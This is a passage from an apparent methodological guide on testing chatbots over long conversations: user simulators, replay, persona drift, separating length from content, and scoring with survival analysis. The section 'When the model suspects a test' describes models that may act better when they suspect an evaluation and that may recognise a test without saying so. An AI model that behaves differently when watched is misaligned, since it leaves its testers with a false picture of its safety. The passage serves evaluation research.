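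The real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, over seven messages. GPT-5.2, when given a detailed persona, wrote 2,102 words in the same number of messages. Simulated users also expressed more joy, gave more praise, and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulators cause too little friction, which could make chatbots look more capable than they are. The real users may have given less praise partly because they talked to a range of chatbots, some of which may have given worse answers than GPT-4o-mini, the model that answered the simulated users.

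A simulator could invalidate the bookkeeper's test by revealing too much too early. If it states in its first message that she works weekends, knows nobody in town and feels shut out by her colleagues, the target model no longer has to piece this together by turn 41.

### Simulators trained on real users

A model trained to write the user's messages in real chats sounds more like a user but often loses track of the task. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix this with UserLM-2.0, which they released in October. They first trained a small model on users' messages from WildChat, then had it talk to an assistant and rewarded it for conveying everything the user wanted, ending at the right time and fooling a detector trained to recognise simulated users. They retrained the detector every 25 steps, because a simulator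 trained against a fixed detector learned to fool it by settling on a narrow range of lengths, without sounding more natural.

To track how users reveal what they want, the researchers split each task into pieces of information. Real users gave 56% of these in their first message, while two prompted models gave 70% to 77%. Older trained simulators revealed less at first, but many of their messages were unrelated to the task. Unrelated messages made up 31.2% of the output of UserLM-8B, one of these older simulators, compared with 6.9% of real users' messages and 4.3% of UserLM-2.0's.

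Gul and colleagues count a simulated conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the task, ends properly, avoids basic errors such as switching roles, and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors.

| User | Valid conversations | Cost per 100 valid conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 6.7% | $205.20 |
| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier trained simulator | 14.1% | $2.14 |
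| UserLM-2.0 | 46.2% | $0.11 |
| Real users | 80.2% | – |

Fooling one detector out of three is a lenient standard. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0 rated its conversations, on average, only 9.4% likely to be real.

Keeping only the valid conversations also skews the sample toward simpler tasks. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations for 91% of tasks with one piece of information but only 13% of tasks with seven. If a tester starts with equal numbers of tasks at each level from one to seven and discards the invalid conversations, the share of the simplest tasks rises from 14% to 28%, and the share of the most complex falls to 4%. Weighting each level back to its intended share can correct this.

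In the reward stage of its training, UserLM-2.0 also practised only on conversations with at most five user messages. The bookkeeper's chat has 30.

#### Passing as human

In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on 8,040 customer-service chats from a mobile app. The simulator first learned to imitate customers' messages. It then talked to a fixed assistant and was rewarded when its interest in the merchant's offer rose and fell as the real customer's had. For each of 500 sessions, judges saw a real and a simulated chat with the same customer profile and had to pick the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time when general-purpose models simulated the customer, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when the trained simulator did.

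The simulators also differed in how often their customers left contact details. About 51% of the real customers did, compared with 5.8% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer, 79.7% with Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, and 50.5% with the trained simulator. A tester who wants to know how often the bookkeeper closes the chat or agrees to call a friend needs a simulator that makes such decisions about as often as people do, which natural wording doesn't guarantee.

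In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) also suggest that simulated conversations can each be plausible without being representative as a group. For example, a thousand simulated bookkeepers might all be believable, yet all mention their loneliness at about the same point. Veyret and colleagues trained small models on support chats from a telecommunications company. In 333 comparisons, 16 volunteers struggled to tell the best model's conversations from real ones, but a classifier did so with 97.7% accuracy. The model had written both sides of those conversations, so the classifier may partly have recognised the simulated assistant. When the model replaced only one customer message in a real chat, the classifier's accuracy fell to 77.9%, still well above chance.

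### Rankings are easier to get right than rates

A simulator can be useful without passing as human. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations, averaging about 15 turns, in which 107 paid workers used one of nine models to solve a maths problem or write a document. They then had GPT-4o play the users and a second copy rate the assistants. They compared these ratings with the workers' own across 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one difficulty level or document type.

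With a plain role-play prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the prompt included a profile of the person, with details such as how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. A conversation with a paid worker cost $5.33 for maths and $6.50 for documents, while one with a simulator given a profile cost about $0.10.

Chen and colleagues found even closer agreement in a smaller comparison. They ranked seven assistants by how many simulated customers left contact details, and the ranking nearly matched the one they got when people played the same customers (a rank correlation of 0.96).

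These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. If an easy simulated customer adds ten percentage points to every agent's success rate, every rate is too high, but the ranking doesn't change. A simulator can therefore be good enough to compare models but not to estimate how often they fail. The ranking also becomes less reliable if the simulator is easier on some models than on others.

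*SimulatorArena* extracted its user profiles from the same people's real conversations, which a tester with a new product may not have. In its document task, people rated seven of the nine assistants about equally, so part of the correlation may come from the gap between those seven and the two weak ones.

### Most of the evidence is about tasks

The people in these studies wanted a refund, a document or the answer to a maths problem. A task like this gives the user a list of facts to convey and often a clear point to stop. The bookkeeper has neither by turn 33. Liu and colleagues included chats about mental health but kept only conversations with a single coherent task, which would have excluded the bookkeeper's. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to open-ended social conversations.

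It isn't clear which way a simulator's error would go. An overly cooperative simulator might hide a danger by immediately accepting the model's suggestion to call a friend, or exaggerate one by accepting the model's claim to be lonely and answering with affection. *PRISM-X* found that simulated users had the opposite influence on a model from real users, which is a reason to check simulators on personal conversations before trusting them there.

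### What paid participants can add

People can provide that check, but the design of the study affects how seriously they take the conversation. Dou and colleagues found that random assignments lead to shallow exchanges, so they let workers choose a problem or topic. Before writing a document, workers also had to answer at least six questions about what they wanted to say.

One person per scenario is not enough to judge a simulated user against. In 34 cases, two workers tackled the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in about a third of these pairs only one reached the right answer. The difference between a simulated user's result and one person's may therefore be no larger than the difference between two people.

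Cost limits how far people can replace simulators. At the rates Dou and colleagues paid per message, a 60-turn conversation would cost $20 to $28. Putting an upper bound of about 1% on a failure rate takes 300 conversations without a failure, which would cost roughly $6,000 to $8,500. Personal subjects such as loneliness are also hard to test with paid participants, because those who aren't lonely have to act and those who are may be harmed by the replies the tester is looking for.

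Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend running the full test with simulators and repeating a smaller part with people. That part should cover every domain and include both easy and hard tasks, and the report should state whether the ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same. They also advise using separate sets of human conversations to improve a simulator and to evaluate it. For the bookkeeper, participants could read the first 32 turns and write her messages from turn 33 on, where simulators are least tested.

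### Simulators drift too

A simulated user is a language model playing a character, so it is also prone to persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* measured this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, in which four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. After every four turns, judge models rated 18 symptoms in the latest messages, for a total score between 0 and 54. Without correction, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, which means the models showed little of their assigned character by the end.

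The researchers tried three kinds of correction. All of them went only to the simulator and affected only its next message.

| Correction | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to stay in character | 22–27% |
| The full character description again | 35–38% |
| A new instruction about the symptoms that had changed | 87% |

For the third kind, another model compared each symptom with its level in the first four turns and wrote two to four sentences on what to adjust. The average still fell to 18.9, partly because the students had begun to drift before the first correction. Sending the two fixed messages only after drift appeared worked no better overall than sending them on a schedule.

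Some of the decline may not mean that the simulator fell out of character. A student who has finished describing a chaotic lesson may have fewer chances to seem inattentive, and the judges saw only the latest four turns. But a simulator that changes for any reason can distort a long test. If the simulated bookkeeper grows calmer and more articulate, the target model may seem to recover by turn 60 only because its user has become easier to help.

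The simulated user is supposed to change, so correcting her back to her first four turns would be wrong. The tester could instead set a target for each stage, such as tired at turn 19, lonely at turn 33 and suspicious at turn 41. These targets should depend on the tested model's replies, or she will become suspicious even after a reply that would have reassured a real person. The tester should also score the simulator's messages separately, to see whether each change came from the plan, the tested model's replies or the simulator's drift.

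### Replay keeps real messages but changes the partner

In replay, a real person wrote every user message, but that person was answering another model. Suppose the bookkeeper in the recording accuses her colleagues at turn 41, the original model agrees at turn 42, and she writes at turn 43, "Thank you, I knew I wasn't imagining it." If the new model asks for evidence at turn 42, her thanks make no sense. The new model may correct her, apologise for a claim it never made, or conclude that something is odd. None of these reactions would be a fair measure of how it treats lonely people.

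A test that replays recorded user messages to a new model can keep the history coherent in two ways. It can restore the original reply before sending the next recorded message, as *DelusionEval* does. Each user message then follows the reply it was written to answer, but the new model never has to continue from its own earlier replies. Alternatively, the test can stop after one new reply, as Williams and colleagues do with ChatGPT traffic. Both methods show how a model continues a conversation shaped by another model, and it may behave differently in a conversation of its own.

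Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues directly measured how another model's earlier replies affect a model's performance in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They had one model write the early replies and a second write only the last one, then compared the results with conversations in which the second model wrote every reply. On a test of following instructions over several turns, the switch changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points, about as much as the gap between GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. On a test of answering questions about a passage, it changed the score by up to four points in either direction.

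Some models got worse after almost any other model's replies, and others got better. Khraishi and colleagues gave each model one number for how much its replies affect the model that takes over, and another for how sensitive it is to the models before it. Together these numbers accounted for about 70% of the variation in the changes. A replay can therefore favour one model over another even when both receive identical text. The tests used short tasks, so the size of the effect in a conversation about loneliness is unknown.

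Replays of real traffic can still produce useful forecasts, though Williams and colleagues' results are more mixed than the successes described earlier suggest. Across the 20 kinds of failure they tracked for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that each failure would be as common as it was in the previous model. But for eight of the 11 failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was more accurate than that assumption.

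A tester who needs more than one new reply can replay the conversation up to a chosen point and let a simulator continue. The simulator should write like the real user. If the bookkeeper has written 20 short, hurried messages, a polished paragraph at turn 41 would change the conversation by its style alone. The tester can give the simulator the real messages as examples to imitate, and check that length, tone and spelling stay similar after the handover.

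### The app and the API can behave differently

The bookkeeper uses an app, but most automated tests send messages through an API (application programming interface), which lets software reach a model directly. The app may add its own system prompt, safety filters or other features, so the same model can behave differently in the app than in the tests.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used Kimi K2 to play the user in conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. The conversations started from 14 situations involving mania, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. Kimi K2 played out each situation with both models, through both the ChatGPT website and the API endpoints that OpenAI provides for testing the site's models. This produced 56 conversations of 40 turns (20 exchanges) each. Research assistants copied the website messages across by hand. Two of the assistants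 rated each reply in the study for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. GPT-5 differed less between the two, and its behaviour was more harmful and less helpful on the website. Testing through the API therefore exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, though even on the website GPT-5 showed only about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o.

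Each combination of model and interface had only one conversation per situation, and two long conversations can diverge by chance. The raters also agreed only moderately on individual behaviours (a correlation of 0.41). But the main results held for each rater's scores, including those of an automated judge.

When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely. A result for "GPT-5" is therefore incomplete without the date, the interface and the exact endpoint. They used temporary chats to keep one conversation from influencing the next, so their website results don't include any effect of memory between chats. Testers who can't copy thousands of messages by hand can run the full test through the API and repeat a small sample in the app to see whether the two differ enough to change the conclusion.

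### When the model suspects a test

Unrealistic users can also reveal to a model that it is being tested, and the model may then behave differently than it would with a real person.

OpenAI says on its alignment research site that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. If a model behaves better than usual because it suspects it is being tested, the test will underestimate its failures. The test could also overestimate them, if a model decides that the bookkeeper is fictional and plays along with a romance it would have declined with a real user.

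Models are less likely to suspect a test when the user's turns come from real conversations. OpenAI replays production traffic partly because models easily recognise traditional evaluations. Williams and colleagues found that models given the opening turns of production conversations concluded they were being evaluated about as often as they do in actual use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

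Outside testers rarely have that traffic, but they can make simulated users harder to recognize. Simulators differ from people in habits such as writing long, tidy messages and giving all the facts at once. These habits are plausible clues, though these studies don't establish which ones models detect. A tester can change one habit at a time and count how often the model mentions a test. The absence of a mention is weaker evidence than a mention, since a model can identify a conversation as a likely test without writing so. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-deployment testing that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so the absence of a mention may become even less informative.

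To see how suspicion affects failures, it is better to run the same path twice, with the same facts in the same order, once with a bookkeeper whose messages are polished and once with one who writes like a real user. Comparing failures in suspicious and unsuspicious conversations won't reveal the effect of suspicion, because a strange request can cause both suspicion and failure. If suspicion falls and failures rise in the second version, the polished test probably made the model look safer than it is. The natural wording could also have caused some failures, for example by being harder to understand, so the tester should read the failed replies before attributing all the extra failures to the drop in suspicion.

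## Separating the effect of length from the effect of content

Putting the bookkeeper's accusation into a new chat can show that something in the earlier conversation changed the model's reply, but not what caused the change. By turn 41, the input holds 40 earlier messages and thousands of extra tokens, and the subject has moved from invoices to loneliness. Plotting failures against turn number in ordinary logs doesn't identify the cause either, because long conversations may differ from short ones from the start, as long comment threads do. The tester has to build conversations that differ in only one respect at a time.

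### One final message after many prefixes

The final message must be the same in every conversation, because the latest message strongly influences how a model replies. It must also make sense without any history. The bookkeeper could write, "My colleagues have agreed among themselves to shut me out. That's what is happening, isn't it?" The model fails if it agrees without asking for evidence.

The tester then varies the prefix. To separate the number of turns from the amount of text, the tester can compare 40 turns with ten turns whose messages are four times as long. To test the effect of the subject, the tester needs three versions of the prefix: one where the subject never changes, one where it changes to something harmless, and one where it changes to the subject suspected of causing failures. The failure rates below are invented.

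| Prefix | Invoices only | Invoices, then gardening | Invoices, then loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns, 2,000 tokens | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| 10 turns, 8,000 tokens | 6% | 7% | 18% |
| 40 turns, 8,000 tokens | 7% | 8% | 30% |

With no prefix at all, the rate is 4%, which is the effect of the final message alone. Each step through the table then identifies something else:

- From the first row to the second, only the amount of text grows.
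- From the second row to the third, the number of turns grows while the text stays equal. The messages also become shorter, which is unavoidable.
- From the first column to the second, the subject changes.
- From the second column to the third, the new subject is loneliness instead of gardening.

In this example, the extra turns add one percentage point when the conversation stays on invoices and 12 when it moves to loneliness. The 11-point difference between those effects is the *interaction* of length and content. Averaging over the columns would give an effect of about five points, which doesn't match the effect in any column. Interactions take a lot of data to establish. Even with 200 independent prefixes in each cell, the 95% margin of error on the 11 points is about ten points either way.

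The prefixes must not change the right answer. If the bookkeeper has mentioned that a colleague confessed to the plan, the model is right to agree with her, so her talk of loneliness should contain no new facts about the office.

Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, ran a small version of this design. They asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, either immediately or after 5, 10, 15 or 20 exchanges. The exchanges consisted of procedural confirmations, talk about related subjects, talk about invented terms, or misleading talk meant to push the model towards the wrong answer. With procedural confirmations, correct answers became more likely relative to wrong ones in all three models as the conversation grew. But with misleading talk, one of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, became less accurate in longer conversations and said "I don't know" less often.

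### Changing the order and removing the history

Testers can also swap the order of the invoice and loneliness segments in the long prefix. The length and content stay the same, so any change in the failure rate comes from the order. If the rate drops from 30% to 10% when the invoices come last, recent talk matters most, and a few practical questions might be enough to return the model to its usual behavior. If it stays near 30%, the talk of loneliness still has an effect 20 turns later. The segments must make sense in either order, so neither can refer to the other.

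*Persistent Personas* varied both question order and conversation length. The researchers generated each conversation of more than 100 exchanges twice, with the user's questions in a different order each time. They then cut each version at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full conversation, and asked the same test questions after each cut. This let them test ten lengths without generating a separate conversation for each.

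The last comparison is to send the final message alone in a fresh conversation. This works only if the message is self-contained, and many real ones are not. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, had GPT-5.4-mini answer the last user message of 180 real conversations with the full history, with no history, and with a summary of at most 160 words. A judge model estimated that removing the history changed the answer in a way that could affect the user's actions in 44.7% of cases, and that replacing it with the summary did so in 30.8%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition and did not check how often two answers to the same full conversation differ. Testers should run every condition several times to measure that variation.

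A prefix also contains the model's own replies, which may matter more than anything the user wrote. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed recorded conversations with five models and replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by only .027, but scores rose by .223 on tasks that required calls to software tools and fell by .133 on programming tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts of the code were useful.

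Replacing the replies also shortened the input, which could itself have raised the scores. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the filler word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In 264 conversations, the scores rose by .068 with the long filler and .069 with the short one, so the content of the replies mattered rather than their length. The researchers also reran 40 conversations without edits to measure how many failures disappear on a second attempt anyway.

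### Adding off-topic turns

*PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) kept the test fixed and varied the number of off-topic turns before it. In each of 1,000 conversations, the user reveals a phone number, email address, credit card number or US social security number in the opening turn. Up to six unrelated exchanges (12 turns) follow. A final message asks for the secret in a neutral, justified or urgent way.

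The three models repeated the secret in response to at least one of these requests in 38.7% to 54.6% of conversations. The number of off-topic exchanges made little difference. Its association with leakage, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.07 to 0.11, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for the type of secret. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gave out email addresses in 78% of its replies and social security numbers in 0.1%.

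Off-topic exchanges add turns, text and a new subject at the same time, so a large effect would have been hard to attribute to any one of them. A small effect suggests that none of the three matters much over this range, unless their effects cancel out. Each conversation was also tested at only one length. Testing the same conversation with zero to six inserted exchanges would have kept differences between conversations from affecting the comparison. Whether repeating a phone number counts as a failure also depends on who is asking, since a user who wants their own number back would be annoyed by a refusal.

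Myung likewise found that the mixture of subjects mattered more than the number of turns. In one test, models had to send each request to the right tool, such as a calculator or a weather service. Accuracy showed no steady trend between 6 and 15 turns, but it fell from 98% in conversations with two tools to 64% in those with five.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

People often cite the drop from 90% to 65% that Laban and colleagues reported as evidence that long conversations harm performance. Their paper, first posted in 2025 and published at the ICLR conference in 2026, covers six kinds of task: code, database queries, tool calls, school maths, table captions and summaries. The relative loss averaged 39% across models and tasks.

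As a control, the researchers gave models all the pieces of a split task in one message, as a list. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording needed to split the task can't explain most of the drop when the pieces arrived over several messages.

Splitting a task at all reduced reliability more than increasing the number of pieces did. The researchers divided 31 tasks into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable with only two pieces, and the loss did not grow in proportion as the number of pieces increased. These tasks were more complex than most, which may have made the first split unusually harmful.

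Most of the loss was in consistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Good runs scored about 16% lower, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A tester who runs each conversation once could easily mistake a bad run for an effect of length.

The experiment still can't separate the number of turns from the late arrival of information, because the split tasks had both.

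### Users who change their minds

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026) extended this work to users who revise details or switch to a related task. Each conversation ends with the original task, so the original answer key still applies. The researchers tested nine models on school maths, database queries, web research and software repair. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy.

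| Conversation | Maths | Database | Research | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two details revealed late | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two details revised | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

The three middle rows all have three user messages, so the differences between them can't come from the number of turns. Switching tasks hurt performance most in maths and database queries, and late details hurt it most in research. The last row has both more turns (seven user messages) and more changes, so it can't be used to separate their effects.

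Together, the six changes cut the nine models' maths accuracy by 16% to 23% relative to its single-message level. The software results ranged from no loss for DeepSeek V3.2 to a score of zero for three models. At least one of those three, GPT-5.1, had used up its allowance of tool calls, so its zero partly reflects a limit the researchers set.

#### A control with neutral turns

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) added the control that the earlier experiments lacked. Its simulated users add, replace and withdraw requirements. A user might ask for one programming language and later choose another, or set a condition and then drop it. The researchers kept a withdrawn condition only if obeying it would change the grade.

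In the control, the user states the final requirements in the first turn and then sends neutral messages confirming that nothing has changed. These conversations have exactly as many turns as the ones with changes, and the user's messages are of similar total length (13,200 characters on average, against 14,600). Qwen3.5-122B completed 125 tasks under each condition, with these mean scores:

| Task | Number | Single turn | Neutral turns | Changing intent |
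|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 21 | .952 | .667 | .667 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | .600 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | .400 |
| Database queries | 21 | .952 | .952 | .571 |
| Tool calls | 21 | .952 | .952 | .667 |
| Table captions | 24 | .499 | .497 | .219 |
| Summaries | 18 | .294 | .321 | .188 |
| All | 125 | .778 | .734 | .469 |

The total loss is .778 − .469 = .309. Of this, .778 − .734 = .044 is associated with the number of turns, and .734 − .469 = .265 is associated with the changes. By this calculation, the changes explain about 86% of the loss.

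The small loss from turn count comes entirely from maths, where the model solved 20 of 21 problems in a single turn and 14 after neutral turns. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the model committing to an answer too early. On the other 104 tasks, the average score was .743 in a single turn and .747 after neutral turns, so the loss there came from the changes. In maths, the changes added nothing to the loss from the turns. The share of the overall loss due to each therefore depends on how many maths problems the test contains.

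The .265 gap also has more than one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues warn that their control does not separate the effects of message order, the wording of the changes, and whether requirements were replaced or withdrawn. The control also states the whole task at the start, whereas the other conversations reveal it gradually, so some of the gap may be the effect that Laban and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the number of turns alone does not explain the loss.

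In the main experiment, eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks in a single turn and 18% to 26% in the conversations with the most changes. Those conversations were also longer. The study ran the control with neutral turns on only one model, so it can't show how much of the drop in the other seven came from length and how much from the changes.

#### Restating the task at the end

Researchers can also restate the complete, current task at the end of the conversation, leaving the earlier turns in place. In a separate run by Zhang and colleagues, this raised Qwen's score from .367 to .549, still far below .778. When Tack and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on database queries after task switches, a full restatement raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the task was given in a single message. So part of the loss comes from the model failing to work out what the user now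 wants, but some of it remains even after a full restatement.

Restatements can also hide a failure by accident. In a live customer-service test, Zhang and colleagues found no loss from changing intent when the simulated user summed up the final request before ending the conversation. Without that summary, the score fell from .697 to .594. If the simulated bookkeeper recaps her situation in the final message, the recap may erase the effect of the previous 40 turns.

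### How far accuracy results carry over to safety

Maths problems are convenient for these experiments because their answers don't depend on what came before. But some safety failures can happen because the model remembers the earlier conversation. A model fails the tests by Laban and colleagues when it loses track of what the user said, whereas a model that had lost track of the phone number would pass *PrivDrift*. A model that remembers every detail of the bookkeeper's suspicions may be better at helping with her spreadsheet and also at telling her what she wants to hear.

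*Persistent Personas* measured several outcomes after the same prefixes and found different trends, none of which could have been inferred from the others. As the assigned characters faded, the models refused more harmful requests, because the characters had made them less safe. In task-focused conversations, the models became worse at following precise instructions about form.

The most direct evidence on harmful replies comes from Moore and colleagues' replays of donated logs. Each additional 100 messages of history raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and of relationship-building replies by about 6, after allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way in the conversation. Sycophancy did not clearly change. But the added messages came from the same troubled conversations, so the model received more disturbing content as well as more text. Replacing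 them with an equal amount of ordinary talk would show how much of the increase is due to length. The comparison should also use the same passages at every length, because only long conversations have hundreds of earlier messages to add.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) applies similar controls to honesty. A user presses a model to accept a wrong answer to a factual question. The test compares telling the model to reset the conversation, which leaves the pressure in the history, with deleting that history. Another control mentions the wrong answer earlier but argues for it less directly, which helps separate the effect of pressure from that of exposure to the answer. A tester could do the same with the bookkeeper's accusation by having her mention it once in passing in some prefixes and argue for it in others.

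The designs therefore carry over to safety, honesty and persona, but the effect sizes do not. Laban and colleagues say their results don't establish whether models get lost in more open-ended tasks.

### What a fixed path leaves out

Holding the user's messages fixed makes a comparison clean because the user can't react to the model's replies. Li and colleagues state that their estimates exclude any effect that works through what the user writes next. This may leave out little in a maths problem, but in the bookkeeper's conversation it may leave out the main danger, which is the mutual influence between user and chatbot that Mehta and colleagues found in the donated logs.

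*AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language can increase over long conversations between simulated users and a chatbot, and that giving the chatbot a running score of such language can reduce or reverse the increase. If a test fixes the user's messages in advance, the user can't get worse after a bad reply or calm down after a good one. The test may therefore make a harmful model look better than it is and a helpful one look worse.

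Free conversations can still have controls. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares two conditions in which a simulated user and a chatbot talk for 16 turns, by the paper's count. The instructions about the user's distress are the same in both conditions, but the user also has a delusional belief in one of them. The design matches length and distress, though the two conversations can develop differently.

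### Running fixed and free conversations side by side

A tester can measure how much of an effect passes through the user by combining free conversations with replays:

1. Start every conversation from the same prefix, ending with the accusation at turn 41.
2. Insert a reply at turn 42 that agrees with her in half of the conversations and asks for evidence in the other half.
3. Let a simulator play the bookkeeper freely up to turn 59, with the target model writing the other replies, and score the reply at turn 60.
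4. Replay both sets of recorded user messages after both versions of turn 42, with the target model writing new replies.

The replays might give these failure rates at turn 60 (again invented):

| Reply at turn 42 | User messages recorded after agreement | User messages recorded after a request for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 35% | 16% |
| Asks for evidence | 26% | 10% |

The top-left and bottom-right cells replay conversations that developed freely, so their results should roughly match the free results. If they don't, the replay is distorting the model's behaviour. The 25-point difference between the two cells is the full effect of agreeing at turn 42.

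The other two cells separate that effect into two parts. When the user messages are fixed to those in the right-hand column, agreement raises the failure rate from 10% to 16%. These 6 points come from the reply and its influence on the model's later replies, and the remaining 19 come from the change in the bookkeeper's messages. With the left-hand messages, the first part is 9 points and the second is 16. A test that used only a fixed path would have measured an effect of 6 or 9 points and missed most of the harm.

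As in any replay, some messages in the mixed cells won't fit the new replies, so the tester should read a sample and leave out conversations where the mismatch changes the meaning. A simulator may react differently from a lonely person, so a few of the free conversations should have a human participant from turn 43.

Free conversations take more computation than single replies to fixed prefixes, because the simulator and the target model have to generate every turn. The tester can therefore run the full grid of prefixes first, then run free conversations only for the cells with the most failures and a few ordinary ones. The ordinary cells provide a comparison, and they are needed because a conversation that looks safe with a fixed prefix may still fail once the user can respond.

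## Scoring long transcripts and reporting the result

A test with a fixed prefix produces one reply to grade, while a free conversation of 60 turns produces 30, so the tester has to decide what to count.

### What to count

The two simplest measures are the share of replies that fail and the share of conversations with at least one failure. A tester can also record which turn the first failure occurs in, how severe it is, and whether the model recovers.

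These measures can rank the same two models differently. Suppose each model holds 100 conversations of 60 turns. In 20 of its conversations, Model A makes one mild mistake at turn 12 and corrects it in its next reply. In eight of its conversations, Model B endorses a delusion at turn 42 and in every later reply.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with any failure | 20% | 8% | B |
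| Replies that fail | 0.7% | 2.7% | A |
| Turn of first failure | 12 | 42 | B |
| Severity | Mild | Severe | A |
| Failing conversations that recover | 20 of 20 | 0 of 8 | A |

Such a swap occurred in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), which tested how long six models could keep an interactive story consistent with a film's plot. GPT-5.2 lasted longest, averaging 32.9 turns by the paper's count. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged only 15.9 but got further through the plot and fulfilled more of the story's commitments.

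The average turn of first failure is misleading if it covers only the conversations that failed. A model that fails once in 1,000 conversations, at turn 4, would look worse than one that fails in half of them at turn 40.

Counting failures from severity scores requires a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can change the result. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) scores the safety of each reply from −3 to 3 and counts anything below 2 as a failure. It then repeats the analysis with other cutoffs to check whether the comparison between models holds.

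Recovery is the hardest of these to define. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) counts consecutive off-course replies as one episode and codes the recovery as explicit, implicit or partial. The recovery would be explicit if the bookkeeper's model said at turn 44 that it had been too quick to agree about her colleagues, and implicit if it just started asking for evidence.

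The tester also has to decide how long to wait for the model's behaviour to recover. In *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), simulated users disclosed increasingly personal things and then returned to shallow subjects. Four shallow messages later, 30 of 38 changes in the models' behaviour were still detectable, and the median effect was 58% of its original size. A test that ended one reply after the disclosures would have missed this gradual decline.

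Longer conversations give ordinary errors more chances to occur, so *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing the actual success rate with the rate predicted from short tasks. If the failure rate in short tests implies that 74% of conversations should have no failure, but only 60% have none, the *horizon residual* is log(0.74/0.60), or about 0.21. A positive residual means that long conversations fail more often than predicted from short tests, but it does not identify the cause.

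### Conversations that end before they fail

Many conversations end before the tester's chosen limit. A conversation that ends without a failure is *censored*, meaning that nobody knows whether the model would have failed later.

In an invented set of 100 conversations, 10 fail by turn 20. Another 30 then end without a failure, and 12 of the remaining 60 fail by turn 40. The raw count is 22 failures, or 22%. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, treats the 30 that ended differently. Its standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, calculates the share that survives to time *t* as

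S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

where *n*ᵢ is the number of conversations still at risk in period *i* and *d*ᵢ is the number that fail in it. The first period has a survival rate of 1 − 10/100 = 0.90, and the second has 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. Their product is 0.72, so the estimated failure rate by turn 40 is 28%.

In actual use, 22% of conversations contained a failure by turn 40. An estimated 28% would have contained one if none had ended early. A developer who wants to know how many conversations go wrong in use needs the 22% figure. The 28% figure is better for comparing models whose users leave at different times.

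#### When leaving is related to risk

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the 30 conversations that ended would have failed at the same rate as the 60 that continued, which adds six failures. The true overall failure rate could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the 30 would have failed, to 52%, if all of them would have.

This assumption may fail for affectionate and delusional chats. In the logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, romantic messages tended to come before long stretches of conversation. If such conversations are also riskier, those that end early are safer than those that continue, and the estimate is too high. The estimate can also be too low, for example if users leave because a reply has disturbed them. Logs can also record an ending when the relationship continues, as when a user pastes a chatbot's personality into a new chat.

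Splitting the conversations into groups can help. Suppose that 30 of the 100 users were affectionate from the start:

| Opening | Conversations | Fail by turn 20 | Then end | Continue | Fail by turn 40 | Kaplan–Meier failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
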